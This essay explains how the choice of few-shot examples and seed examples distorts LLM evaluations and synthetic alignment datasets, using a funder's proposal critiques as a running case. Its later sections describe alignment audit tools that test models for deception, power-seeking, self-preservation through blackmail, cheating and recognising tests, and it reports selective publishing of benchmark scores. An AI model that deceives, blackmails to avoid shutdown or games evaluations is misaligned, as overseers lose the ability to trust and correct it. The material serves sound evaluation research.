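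Generating more critiques with the same five examples makes the funder more confident but hardly more accurate. A naive 95% interval would contain the true average only about 26% of the time with 300 responses, and about 9% of the time with 3,000. Solomon Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reports a milder case, using data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers. Intervals based on one model judge and one prompt wording did reasonably well with 100 matches but contained the true value only 78% of the time with 2,000.

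*One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each prompt about 100 times on data science tasks, which reveals instability that a single run misses. But 100 runs with the same set of examples still test only that set. The remedy is to draw more sets, and the last row of the table shows that using a new random set for every response reduces the error almost to the naive figure without adding critiques to score. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 this way.

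The naive error is correct for a narrower claim. If the funder plans to use the same five critiques for every future proposal, it doesn't matter how other sets would have done. But testing one set isn't enough to draw a conclusion about expert examples in general.

### Too few requests to compare

Test requests are a sample too, and for expert work the sample is usually small. TASTE, the benchmark of AI safety proposals by Baig and colleagues, has 92 comparisons. If these were independent, the standard error of Claude Fable 5's 60% score would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92), or about five percentage points. The 95% interval would run from 50% to 70%, so the score is barely distinguishable from guessing.

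The other 18 models in the test all scored within the range that guessing could produce. The 19 scores average 52%, with a standard deviation of about five points. Nineteen models guessing independently would produce a similar average and spread, and the best of them would be expected to score about 60%. Fable 5 may still have some real ability, because its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning.

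The true error is probably larger than five points, because the 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals. Four proposals appear ten times each, even after Baig and colleagues capped the number of appearances. Without those four, 52 pairs remain, and Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy falls from 56% to 40%. The 77% estimate for human researchers also varied, from 70% to 82%, when Baig and colleagues tried other ways of choosing which pairs to drop.

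They also tested whether examples help. Some prompts contained researchers' scores and comments on other proposals, and some contained the rubric, the instructions the researchers had followed. The table gives the accuracy of five models.

| Model | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
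| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |

Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored six or seven points higher with examples added to the rubric, but those gains could be chance. Although every prompt was tested on the same pairs, which cancels out some of the error, the standard error of the difference would still be about five points if a quarter of a model's verdicts changed between two prompts. Opus 5's ten-point loss is more suggestive, but it is also the largest loss among these five models, so chance may have exaggerated it. The experiment used only three example sets, one for each part of the benchmark, so it can't show whether other examples would have done better.

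Published error bars often leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of requests. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests AI agents on 89 tasks, and the intervals on its leaderboard reflect only repeated runs of those tasks. Of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other, 4 have intervals that don't overlap. When Messing added the error from the choice of tasks and from the software that runs the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. He notes that Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and accuracy on the wider range of questions it represents. In that report, published by the US standards agency NIST, they recommend statistical models that separate the sources of variation and estimate how difficult each question is.

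### Using more data than the prompt contains

The performance of a five-example prompt can depend on hundreds of other examples if someone used those to choose the five. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argued that researchers had overestimated what models could learn from a few examples because they had tuned their prompts on large sets of labelled questions, which a person with only five examples would not have. The paper uses the term "true few-shot learning" for the case in which the few examples are also the only data for choosing the prompt.

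"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" tested nine models, the largest being GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. Each kind had about 12 possible prompt wordings and only five examples for choosing between them. One method of choosing, cross-validation, puts four examples in the prompt, measures how well the model predicts the answer to the fifth, and repeats this with each example left out in turn. Another adds the examples to the prompt one at a time and measures how well the model predicts each answer before it is added.

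Both methods were only slightly better than choosing a wording at random. They gained 20% to 40% of the difference between the average wording and the best one, and their choices scored 5 to 7 points below the best. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. The chosen wording also had about a 27% chance of lowering accuracy by about 13%. Using up to 40 examples instead of five brought no clear improvement in the models with up to 6.7 billion weights.

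*Alignment Newsletter #152* estimates from these results that typical few-shot scores on this task were 3 to 5 points too high. The overestimate may be smaller, because Perez and colleagues seem to have picked the best wording using the same test questions they used to score it, so its score is probably partly due to luck.

Another experiment used ADAPET, a method that fine-tunes a model on 32 examples. Its published average on a set of eight language tasks was 77.3. When Perez and colleagues chose two of its settings using only the 32 examples, it averaged 73.0 or 73.4, depending on how they chose. Both averages were below the published scores of two earlier methods, 74.1 and 76.8, which ADAPET had appeared to beat.

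All these models are old, so current ones may not show the same losses. But Perez and colleagues' recommendation to count every example that influenced any decision, including the wording of the prompt, still applies. If the funder uses 200 scored critiques to find the best five examples, the method needs 200 scored critiques, and another organisation with only five can't expect the same result.

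### Reporting the score that picked the examples

As with the 490 trials of the greedy search, the highest score is partly luck, so reporting it exaggerates how good the set is. If K sets are equally good and their measured scores differ only by random error with standard deviation σ, the highest score will be too high by an average of

σ × E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)]

where each Z is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The second factor is about 1.2 for five sets and 1.9 for twenty. Zhao and colleagues' search for extra examples on MT-Bench had this problem.

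Real sets differ in quality, so the search is still worthwhile. Suppose the funder tests 20 random sets with 15 critiques each, and the standard deviations are 0.5 and 1.5 points as before. The best set will score about 1.2 points above average. About 0.7 of that is a real advantage that will carry over to new proposals, and the other 0.4 or 0.5 is luck. The ranking of the sets may also be unreliable. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt frequently changed with the conditions of the evaluation, and that rankings were especially unstable when the budget was small.

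Companies can exploit the same effect. Messing cites evidence that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the best score. He estimates that in a sample of 4,676 matches judged by people, choosing the best of 27 equally good variants would add 45 points to a model's Elo rating. If one model judged the matches using one prompt wording, the gain would be 56 points. Averaging over three model judges and five wordings reduced it to 32.

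The remedy is to choose the examples using one group of proposals and report the score on another. Perez and colleagues add that researchers should run the final test once if possible, and otherwise report how many times they ran it. They also suggest that benchmarks keep large test sets private. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. In a small team, a colleague who isn't working on the prompt can keep the test proposals private.

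### Examples that give away the answers

If a test item also appears among the examples, the model can copy its answer. Less obvious overlaps can also allow copying. *CME-SpectrumBench* (Wong, Tennyson and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 190 questions about simulated measurements of materials. Most prompts contained three sets of measurements with their answers, such as the value of an energy level, and a fourth set to analyse. In preliminary tests, models sometimes repeated an answer from the examples instead of analysing the new measurements.

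A model that copies an answer from the examples can earn credit by accident if the correct answer to the new question is similar. The match doesn't have to be exact, because the benchmark gives half marks for an answer that is off by a typical experimental error. Wong and colleagues therefore made sure that the test answers did not overlap with the example answers. This removes the undeserved credit but doesn't stop the copying, so some of the models' wrong answers may be due more to the examples than to an inability to read the data.

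Copying is harder to detect in critiques. Suppose four of the funder's five examples object that a study is too small, and most of the test proposals describe studies that are too small. A model that repeated the objection every time would usually be right, even if it were only copying the examples. The funder could check for this by including a few proposals with large, well-justified samples and counting how often the model still makes the objection.

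Closely related items also need to stay on the same side of the split. In TASTE, each research question had three proposals, and the same proposal could appear in several pairs. Baig and colleagues therefore split their data by research question instead of by pair, so no example discussed a proposal the model was about to judge. The funder could keep all proposals from one applicant together, because a resubmitted proposal often has the same flaws as the original.

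### Raters who grade what they chose

If the people who rated the exemplar pool also grade the model's critiques, their personal tastes count twice. In the earlier example, the raters' liking for polish added 7.5 points out of 100 to the top five critiques' scores. A model that copied only the polish would gain up to 7.5 points from the same raters without making better objections. Raters who didn't care about polish would see no improvement. The same can happen when a model judge picks the examples and then scores the results.

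In TASTE, one researcher supplied about 40% of the labels that count as correct. The examples included researchers' earlier scores and comments under anonymous IDs, and the models had to predict which proposal a particular researcher preferred. One model described this researcher as "a conservative scorer who clusters at 3" and listed the techniques the researcher seemed to like. This can help a model predict that person's scores, but it doesn't make the model a better judge of research. Baig and colleagues noticed this problem and left the examples out of their main evaluation.

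Baig and colleagues avoided another form of circularity when they estimated how well humans would do. The researchers who scored the proposals had discussed them in pairs before settling on their final scores, and discussion partners tend to agree afterwards. Baig and colleagues therefore compared each label with the scores of researchers who had not joined that discussion.

The funder could randomly split the raters into two groups, use one group's ratings to choose the examples, and have the other group grade the critiques without knowing which prompt produced them. This split doesn't correct for tastes that both groups share, so it also helps to include some graders with another background. Chakrabarty and colleagues' general readers and trained writers, for example, would have graded the same passages very differently.

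Using more than one model is especially valuable when models do the grading. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, differences between three judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements between them about particular items accounted for another 17%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%.

### Examples that suit one of the models

Suppose the funder spends a week finding five examples that work well with Claude, then uses them to compare Claude with GPT. If Claude wins, it may be because the examples were chosen to suit it. Lu and colleagues found that the example orders that worked well for one size of GPT-3 did not predict which orders would work well for another. But Perez and colleagues found that the prompt wordings that tested best on one model carried over reasonably well to models of similar size.

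*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this kind of advantage can be. The paper studies tool-calling, in which a model sends commands to other software. Adding a few instructions about longer conversations to the benchmark's standard prompt raised Qwen3-4B's score on such conversations by at least as much as further training by reinforcement learning typically would. A researcher who used the improved prompt only with the trained model could have attributed the prompt's effect to the training.

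In longer conversations, giving the model the earlier messages in its own chat format, rather than as one block of text, raised scores by about 6% to 8%, while changing the random seed shifted them by up to about 3%. These experiments varied the instructions and format, not the examples, but a set of examples chosen for one model could give that model the same kind of unfair advantage.

The funder can compare the models fairly in two ways. It can give both models the same random example sets, so that any effect the sets have on both models equally cancels out when it subtracts one score from the other. Or it can choose examples for each model separately, with the same number of trials and the same development data. The second comparison takes more work, but it is more useful for deciding which model to buy, because the funder would tune the prompt for whichever one it bought.

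### A test that a small team can run

The funder wants to know whether top-rated critiques make better examples than randomly chosen ones, and whether either works better than a clear instruction. It first needs to split its data into three parts. The exemplar pool contains the rated critiques. About ten other proposals are for development, which means trying out instructions and fixing mistakes in the prompt. The final test uses another 12 proposals, from different applicants, that the people writing the prompt don't see.

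The funder then draws five random sets for each of two selection rules and uses every set on all 12 test proposals. All three kinds of prompt contain the same instruction.

| Prompt | Example sets | Critiques per proposal | Critiques in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five critiques from the top twenty | 5 | 5 | 60 |
| Five critiques from the whole pool | 5 | 5 | 60 |
| Instruction only | None | 5 | 60 |

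The critiques written from the instruction alone provide a baseline for checking whether examples help at all. Those written with random examples test whether choosing examples by rating helps, since five average critiques might convey the format as well as five excellent ones. Every prompt is tested on the same proposals, so the effect of an unusually easy or difficult proposal mostly cancels out in the comparison.

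The funder can average the 12 scores for each example set and treat each average as one observation, so each selection rule has five observations, not 60. The spread of those five averages gives a rough idea of how much the choice of set matters.

With standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5 points, the standard error of the difference between the two rules would be about 0.4 points. With so few sets, the funder would need a difference of about one point out of ten to be reasonably sure it wasn't chance. A real advantage of half a point for the top-rated critiques would probably go undetected, so a result of "no clear difference" wouldn't prove the ratings are useless. The calculation also assumes that examples help about equally on every proposal. If they help on some and harm on others, the funder couldn't conclude much about the next hundred proposals from only 12.

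A report on the test should give the average for every example set, including the worst, and explain how the funder drew the sets and how many it tried and discarded. It should also include the full prompts, the model versions and settings, the number of rated critiques used in the selection, and any overlap between the people who rated the pool and those who graded the results. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of 15 small models, found that conclusions about reliability could change with details that researchers often treat as incidental, such as how they scored the generated text. It advises researchers to "report the pipeline, not only the score".

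Results for individual proposals are also worth reporting. If 70% of the critiques are good enough to use, the model may succeed on seven proposals out of ten whichever examples it is given, or it may have a 70% chance of success on every proposal, depending on the examples. In the first case, the funder needs to find out which proposals are too hard for the model. In the second, the funder could generate several critiques with different examples and pick one. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) makes this distinction by estimating a success rate for each question across different phrasings and studying how those rates are distributed.

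### Does this cost too much?

Scoring 180 critiques at 5 to 15 minutes each would take 15 to 45 hours of expert time, and many teams would object that one good prompt and a few dozen outputs have worked well enough for them. Some evidence supports them. In *TREAT* (2025), which evaluates models on programming tasks, most models kept the same rank whichever prompt the researchers used. But scores varied noticeably between prompts on some tasks, including code review, the task most similar to criticising a proposal.

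Using a few prompt wordings and judges gives most of the gain in precision. On the safety benchmark, Messing estimates that using three prompt wordings and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with five wordings, three judges and eight repeats, would cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost. He recommends a small pilot study to find the main sources of variation, then a larger test that concentrates on them. Repeating the same question is often a poor use of the budget. On a multiple-choice benchmark, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as allocating the same number of calls based on a pilot.

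Almost all of the funder's costs come from scoring critiques rather than generating them, so using more example sets adds very little. A cheaper version of the test would use 20 proposals, with one critique from each of the three kinds of prompt and newly drawn examples every time. Scoring those 60 critiques would take 5 to 15 hours. Under the same assumptions, this version could also detect a difference of about one point between the two selection rules, because it draws 20 sets for each rule instead of five. It couldn't show how good any particular set is, so a funder who wanted to use the same five critiques as examples regularly would still have to test them on new proposals.

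## What goes wrong when a few examples seed alignment data and tests?

So far, the funder's five critiques have influenced only the answers a model wrote with them in its prompt. The funder could also have a model generate 1,000 more critiques from these five seed examples, either to train a cheaper reviewing model or to test whether other models can tell good criticism from bad. Each seed would account for about 200 of the new critiques. If one seed wrongly objects that an interview study has too few participants, many of the new critiques could repeat the mistake. Once a model has trained on them, removing the seed from the prompt won't undo what the model learned.

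AI developers generate several kinds of alignment data from a few examples, including instructions with model answers, answers to questions about values, and tests of model behavior. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (2025), a report on building training data, states that the initial data "largely determines the effectiveness of subsequent data synthesis". Seeds can also influence later rounds directly. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes a search for questions that expose bias, which began with 155 seed questions about sex, 16 about race and 10 about religion. The same seeds stayed in later prompts as references for style and structure.

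### Ten handwritten questions become a thousand

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early case. Its 154 generated datasets test for behaviours such as flattery, political bias and a stated desire for power. One model wrote the questions, and a second, trained to predict which replies people prefer, estimated whether each question had the right label. For 133 of the datasets, the first model received only a description, such as a person who "is agreeable", and no examples, so those datasets can't show the effect of seed examples.

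The tests for risks from advanced AI did use seeds. For each behaviour, Perez and colleagues wrote ten questions with two possible answers. Every prompt contained five of the ten, drawn at random and in random order, which allows 30,240 different prompts. From 60,000 candidates, they kept the 500 that the second model scored highest for relevance and correct labelling. They did this once with option A showing the behaviour and once with option B, which gave 1,000 questions per behaviour. One question in the finished test for a desire for power asks whether the model would want to become President of the United States.

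Crowdworkers then checked 100 questions from each dataset and compared them with questions that other workers had written. The generated questions had the right label 93% of the time and averaged 4.13 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 97% and 4.39 for the human-written questions. These are good results, though 93% means about 70 wrong labels in a test of 1,000. The workers also judged each question separately, so a thousand rewordings of one good question would pass both checks.

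The crowdworkers noticed repetition in the datasets made without seeds. One wrote that many items "felt like barely changed or reworded examples of others". Perez and colleagues saw more variety in the longer questions generated from seeds, but they don't report measuring it. Their filter made the repetition worse, because the second model tended to favour the most typical items. One worker had expected more statements from the middle of the scale and found mostly extreme ones. A filter that removes wrong labels may therefore also remove borderline cases.

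Instructions without examples can go wrong too. Perez and colleagues asked a model for statements that someone who shares the philosopher Derek Parfit's beliefs would reject. The model wrote "I support slavery", which nearly everyone rejects. A few seed examples on questions that divide philosophers might have shown the model what the researchers wanted.

### Tools that generate tests on request

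In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated conversations. Its "seed instructions" describe scenarios to try, so they are not seed examples in the sense used above. An auditor model reads one and plays the user in a conversation with the model under test, inventing any tools the scenario needs. A judge model then scores the conversation. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

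The first release had 111 seeds, which Anthropic said were too few to explore many unusual behaviours. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number to 181. With two auditors and three judges, each model received 1,086 scores, but these came from just 181 scenarios. Anthropic warns that absolute scores depend on the proportion of seeds that could bring out the behaviour, which it calls "largely arbitrary". For example, if 18 of the 181 seeds give a model a chance to deceive someone, and it does so in half of them, its overall rate of deception is about 5%. If 36 seeds offered the chance, the same model's rate would be about 10%.

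For this reason, Anthropic advises comparing models with each other instead of relying on absolute scores. That helps, but the mix of seeds can also affect rankings. If one model deceives only to hide its mistakes and another only to make a sale, the model whose trigger appears in more seeds will look worse.

Details within a scenario also affect how models behave. In one set of tests, Anthropic placed models in fictional organisations where they found evidence of wrongdoing. Whether they reported it depended heavily on how much freedom to act their instructions gave them. GPT-5's average whistleblowing score was about 0.25 in the original scenario and below 0.05 without that freedom.

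For Petri 2.0, the team rewrote many seeds to make them more believable. This reduced how often Claude models said they were being tested by a median of 21.7%, and by 47.3% when combined with a filter for unrealistic behaviour by the auditor. But several models also took less initiative of their own. After reading the conversations, the team thought this was probably because the temptations had become less obvious and some models had missed them. A lower score after such a rewrite therefore doesn't necessarily mean better behaviour. Giving the auditor real deployment material may help more than rewording the seeds. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Their measure of how well audits pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, and the rate of cheating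 they found did not change significantly.

Two published Petri results may also come from different tests. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) excluded 24 of the 181 seeds and, to save computing, ran its main experiments on a random 54. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version of the tool, has over 170 built-in seeds and lets users run any subset.

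*Bloom*, released by Anthropic's alignment group (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures one chosen behaviour in depth. Its "seed" is a settings file that contains a description of the behaviour, any example conversations and the choice of models. Bloom generates scenarios from this file, runs them and scores them. Gupta and colleagues compare the file to DNA and say users should always cite it with their results.

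Their test for self-preservation had one example conversation, in which a model resorts to blackmail. They ran three sets of 100 scenarios on each of 16 models, so 4,800 conversations depended on that example. The error bars show how much the three sets differ, but they can't show how a different example would have changed the results. The funder's 300 critiques have the same limitation because they also came from one example set.

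Gupta and colleagues varied the examples in other tests, with mixed effects. When they added two politically charged examples, one from each side, to a request for 100 political questions, the questions became more charged in both directions but kept much the same topics. Bloom's standard prompt includes an instruction not to fixate on the examples, which may have limited the copying. The choice of model also mattered, since GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral questions.

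In a test of whether models favour their own work, the first example raised the scores and further ones added little. The models' rankings stayed fairly similar as the number of examples went from zero to four, with a Kendall's W of 0.66, where 1 means identical rankings. They changed more when the amount of reasoning by Bloom's own models varied (0.38). In another experiment, Bloom correctly distinguished ordinary models from versions instructed to behave oddly for nine of ten odd behaviours without examples, and adding examples made no noticeable difference.

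### How much variety is lost?

In *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026) varied the number of seeds while keeping the dataset the same size. As seeds, they took between 0.1% and 10% of the training problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and had GPT-4.1 write variants of each. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so the smallest seed set had around seven problems with a thousand variants each, and the largest had around 750 with nine each.

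To measure what was lost, they turned every text into an embedding and compared each dataset with a reference set grown from all the training problems. With equally large sets, their two scores are

fidelity = exp(−N/κ)

diversity = exp(−(M − N)/κ)

N is the average distance from a generated text to the nearest reference text. M is the average distance when each generated text is paired with a different reference text, with the pairs chosen to make that average as small as possible. κ is the average distance between two reference texts. Variants of seven problems can each be close to some reference text, which makes N small and fidelity high. But when no two variants can share a reference text, most have to be paired with distant ones, so M is large and diversity is low.

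Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on each of the seven datasets. Its accuracy on new problems correlated at 0.973 with the diversity of the dataset and had no significant correlation with fidelity. The number of seeds drove both accuracy and diversity, so the correlation is less impressive than it looks. The result still shows that a dataset whose items each look right can train a worse model. The problem here was having too few seeds, since a model trained on one rewrite of every GSM8K problem did better than one trained on the originals.

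Some of the narrowing comes from the generating model. In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) gave the same three examples to a base model and its instruction-tuned version and had each write 500 messages for online discussion groups on 20 topics. The tuned model covered 14 topics and the base model 19. Models can also repeat themselves without seed examples. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) asked GPT-5 mini for a batch of five exam questions 200 times, each time in a new conversation. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% nearly duplicated questions from the first 50. For ideas about sustainable packaging, the figure was 4%.

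Base models have their own weakness, which is that they copy directly from their examples. On programming questions, Zhu and colleagues' base model repeated phrases from its three examples, and its output was less varied than the tuned model's.

Variety of style may matter more than variety of subject. In *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), two small models trained to classify what users want both gained significantly from varied style, but only one gained from varied topics, and only slightly. The paper suggests that uniform style lets a model link a way of writing to a category. If the funder's good critiques were all generated from polished seeds and the bad ones from careless seeds, a model trained on them might learn to reward polish.

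### Rotating seeds and keeping the odd ones

The obvious remedy is to use different examples in each prompt. Zhu and colleagues compared this with other methods by measuring the average similarity between generated items, where a lower number means more variety.

| Method | Emails | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, same three examples each time | 0.574 | 0.427 |
| GPT-4o, new random examples each time | 0.511 | 0.463 |
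| GPT-4o, several items in one reply | 0.363 | 0.347 |
| Base model Llama-3.1-70B, same three examples | 0.350 | 0.313 |

Rotating the examples made the emails more varied but the maths problems slightly less varied, and it requires a pool of examples. Asking for several items in one reply worked better on both and needs no extra examples. In Zhu and colleagues' own method, a base model writes drafts and a tuned model corrects them. A small model trained on the corrected drafts solved 29.8% of school maths problems, compared with 22.4% when trained on the base model's output and 17.8% when trained on the tuned model's.

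Another approach is to generate too many items and keep the ones that differ most from the rest. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) scores each candidate c by what it adds to the set E of items already accepted:

D(c; E) = D(E ∪ {c}) − D(E)

Here D can be any measure of a set's variety, such as the number of different phrases in it. The method first removes invalid items, which is essential because nonsense is often very different from everything else.

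A program can also prompt the generator for whatever is missing. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), which tests common sense with trick questions, experts wrote the first seeds. Later prompts listed recent questions to avoid and steered the model towards tools or settings that few accepted questions had used. Four filters removed duplicates, and one of them rejected any repeated combination of tool, object and action. The funder could do the same with the type of flaw, the research field and the verdict.

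Lingo and Chhajer combined a memory of earlier items, a filter for obvious ideas, and prompts that change with each batch. This eliminated near-duplicates, but that result was almost guaranteed because the filter and the measurement used the same similarity threshold. Better evidence is that their method produced 17 or 18 distinct clusters of ideas in every run, while plain prompting produced from 2 to 17.

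### Whose ratings make an example "top-rated"?

Variety among the seeds doesn't help if they all reflect one group's values. Suppose 70% of the funder's raters are statisticians and 30% are doctors. The statisticians give one critique 9 out of 10 and the doctors give it 4, for an average of 7.5. Both groups give another critique 7. The first ranks higher, although the doctors think it is poor. More ratings would make these averages less noisy but wouldn't change the ranking. If the funder uses only top-rated critiques as seeds, the statisticians' preferences could shape all 1,000 new critiques, and the list wouldn't show that the doctors disagreed.

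In *SPICA*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with questions about values, such as whether to believe in God. They recruited 544 Americans from four groups, defined by party (Democrat or Republican) and whether people regularly took part in religious activities. For each question, participants rated the appropriateness of five kinds of answer from 1 to 5: a polite refusal, brief facts, detailed facts, a range of perspectives and an opinion.

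Most systems choose examples by their similarity to the new request. SPICA adds two measures for each group:

stability = −(average, over the answers, of the variance between group members' ratings)

contrast = average, over the members, of the variance between one person's ratings of the different answers

Stability is high when members of a group agree. Contrast is high when individuals clearly prefer some answers to others, and zero for someone who rates all five answers 3. SPICA uses a weighted combination of these measures and similarity to pick examples on which the group has a clear, shared view.

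Chen and colleagues also compared ways of presenting the examples. With GPT-4o, showing a group's most and least preferred answers together worked best, raising ratings by 0.10 points over a prompt without examples. Showing only the preferred answer lowered ratings by 0.04. With the much smaller Llama-3-8B, no format helped reliably.

In the final test, new participants rated GPT-4o's answers to other questions. The table gives the change in each group's average rating compared with using no examples. The usual method chose examples by similarity and showed only the answer that the same group had rated highest.

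| Group | Usual method | SPICA with contrasting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat, religious | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Democrat, not religious | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Republican, religious | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Republican, not religious | −0.11 | +0.05 |

Top-rated answers helped the Democrats but not the Republicans, even though each group's examples came from its own ratings. Under SPICA all four groups gained a little, but non-religious Democrats gained less than they had with top-rated answers. These effects are tiny on a five-point scale. No method was significantly better across all participants, and only one group improved significantly over the usual method (p = 0.044), apparently without a correction for testing four groups. SPICA changed both the choice of examples and their format, so the table can't show which change helped. The design guaranteed only two ratings per group for each question,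 which is very few for measuring agreement.

The groups' ratings are worth keeping apart even though these gains are small, because averaging over everyone removes the differences that SPICA's extra measures were designed to find. When Chen and colleagues merged the four groups into one, those measures added little, and ordinary similarity was largely enough. The funder could store each rater's background with the scores and look closely at critiques that divide the groups. It would then have to decide whether to prefer critiques that everyone finds acceptable or to keep a separate set for each group. Chen and colleagues warn that serving each group its own values could deepen social divisions.

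### How far precautions can go

A few seed examples can still produce a good dataset. Perez and colleagues expanded a test of gender bias from 60 sentences to 3,000, using several rounds of filtering that took 40 hours to develop. The new sentences met each of five criteria at least 97% of the time and gave results in line with the original test, with narrower margins of error. They also covered nearly every occupation in the US labour statistics, though much of that variety came from a list of occupations rather than from the handwritten sentences.

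At the largest scale, no single seed matters much. *FineInstructions* (2026) filled 4.3 million templates to make about 1.08 billion instructions, and no template accounted for more than 0.09% of them. But variety grew slowly with scale. By the paper's formula, ten times as many source documents would yield only about 1.7 times as many templates.

Human review catches common faults more reliably than rare ones. If the funder's experts read 100 of the 1,000 generated critiques, they would almost certainly see a fault that appears in 20% of them, but they would have about a 35% chance of missing one that appears in 1%.

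Larger pools aren't always available, because only a few people may know enough to write the seeds. *SearchInstruct* (2025) had specialists write seed instructions by hand and focus on kinds of question that are hard to generate from documents, such as those that call for subjective judgement. Five such seeds may be more useful than hundreds of ordinary ones. If the funder's experts have time for only five critiques, they can also list the kinds of flaw those five leave out, which takes much less time than writing another critique.
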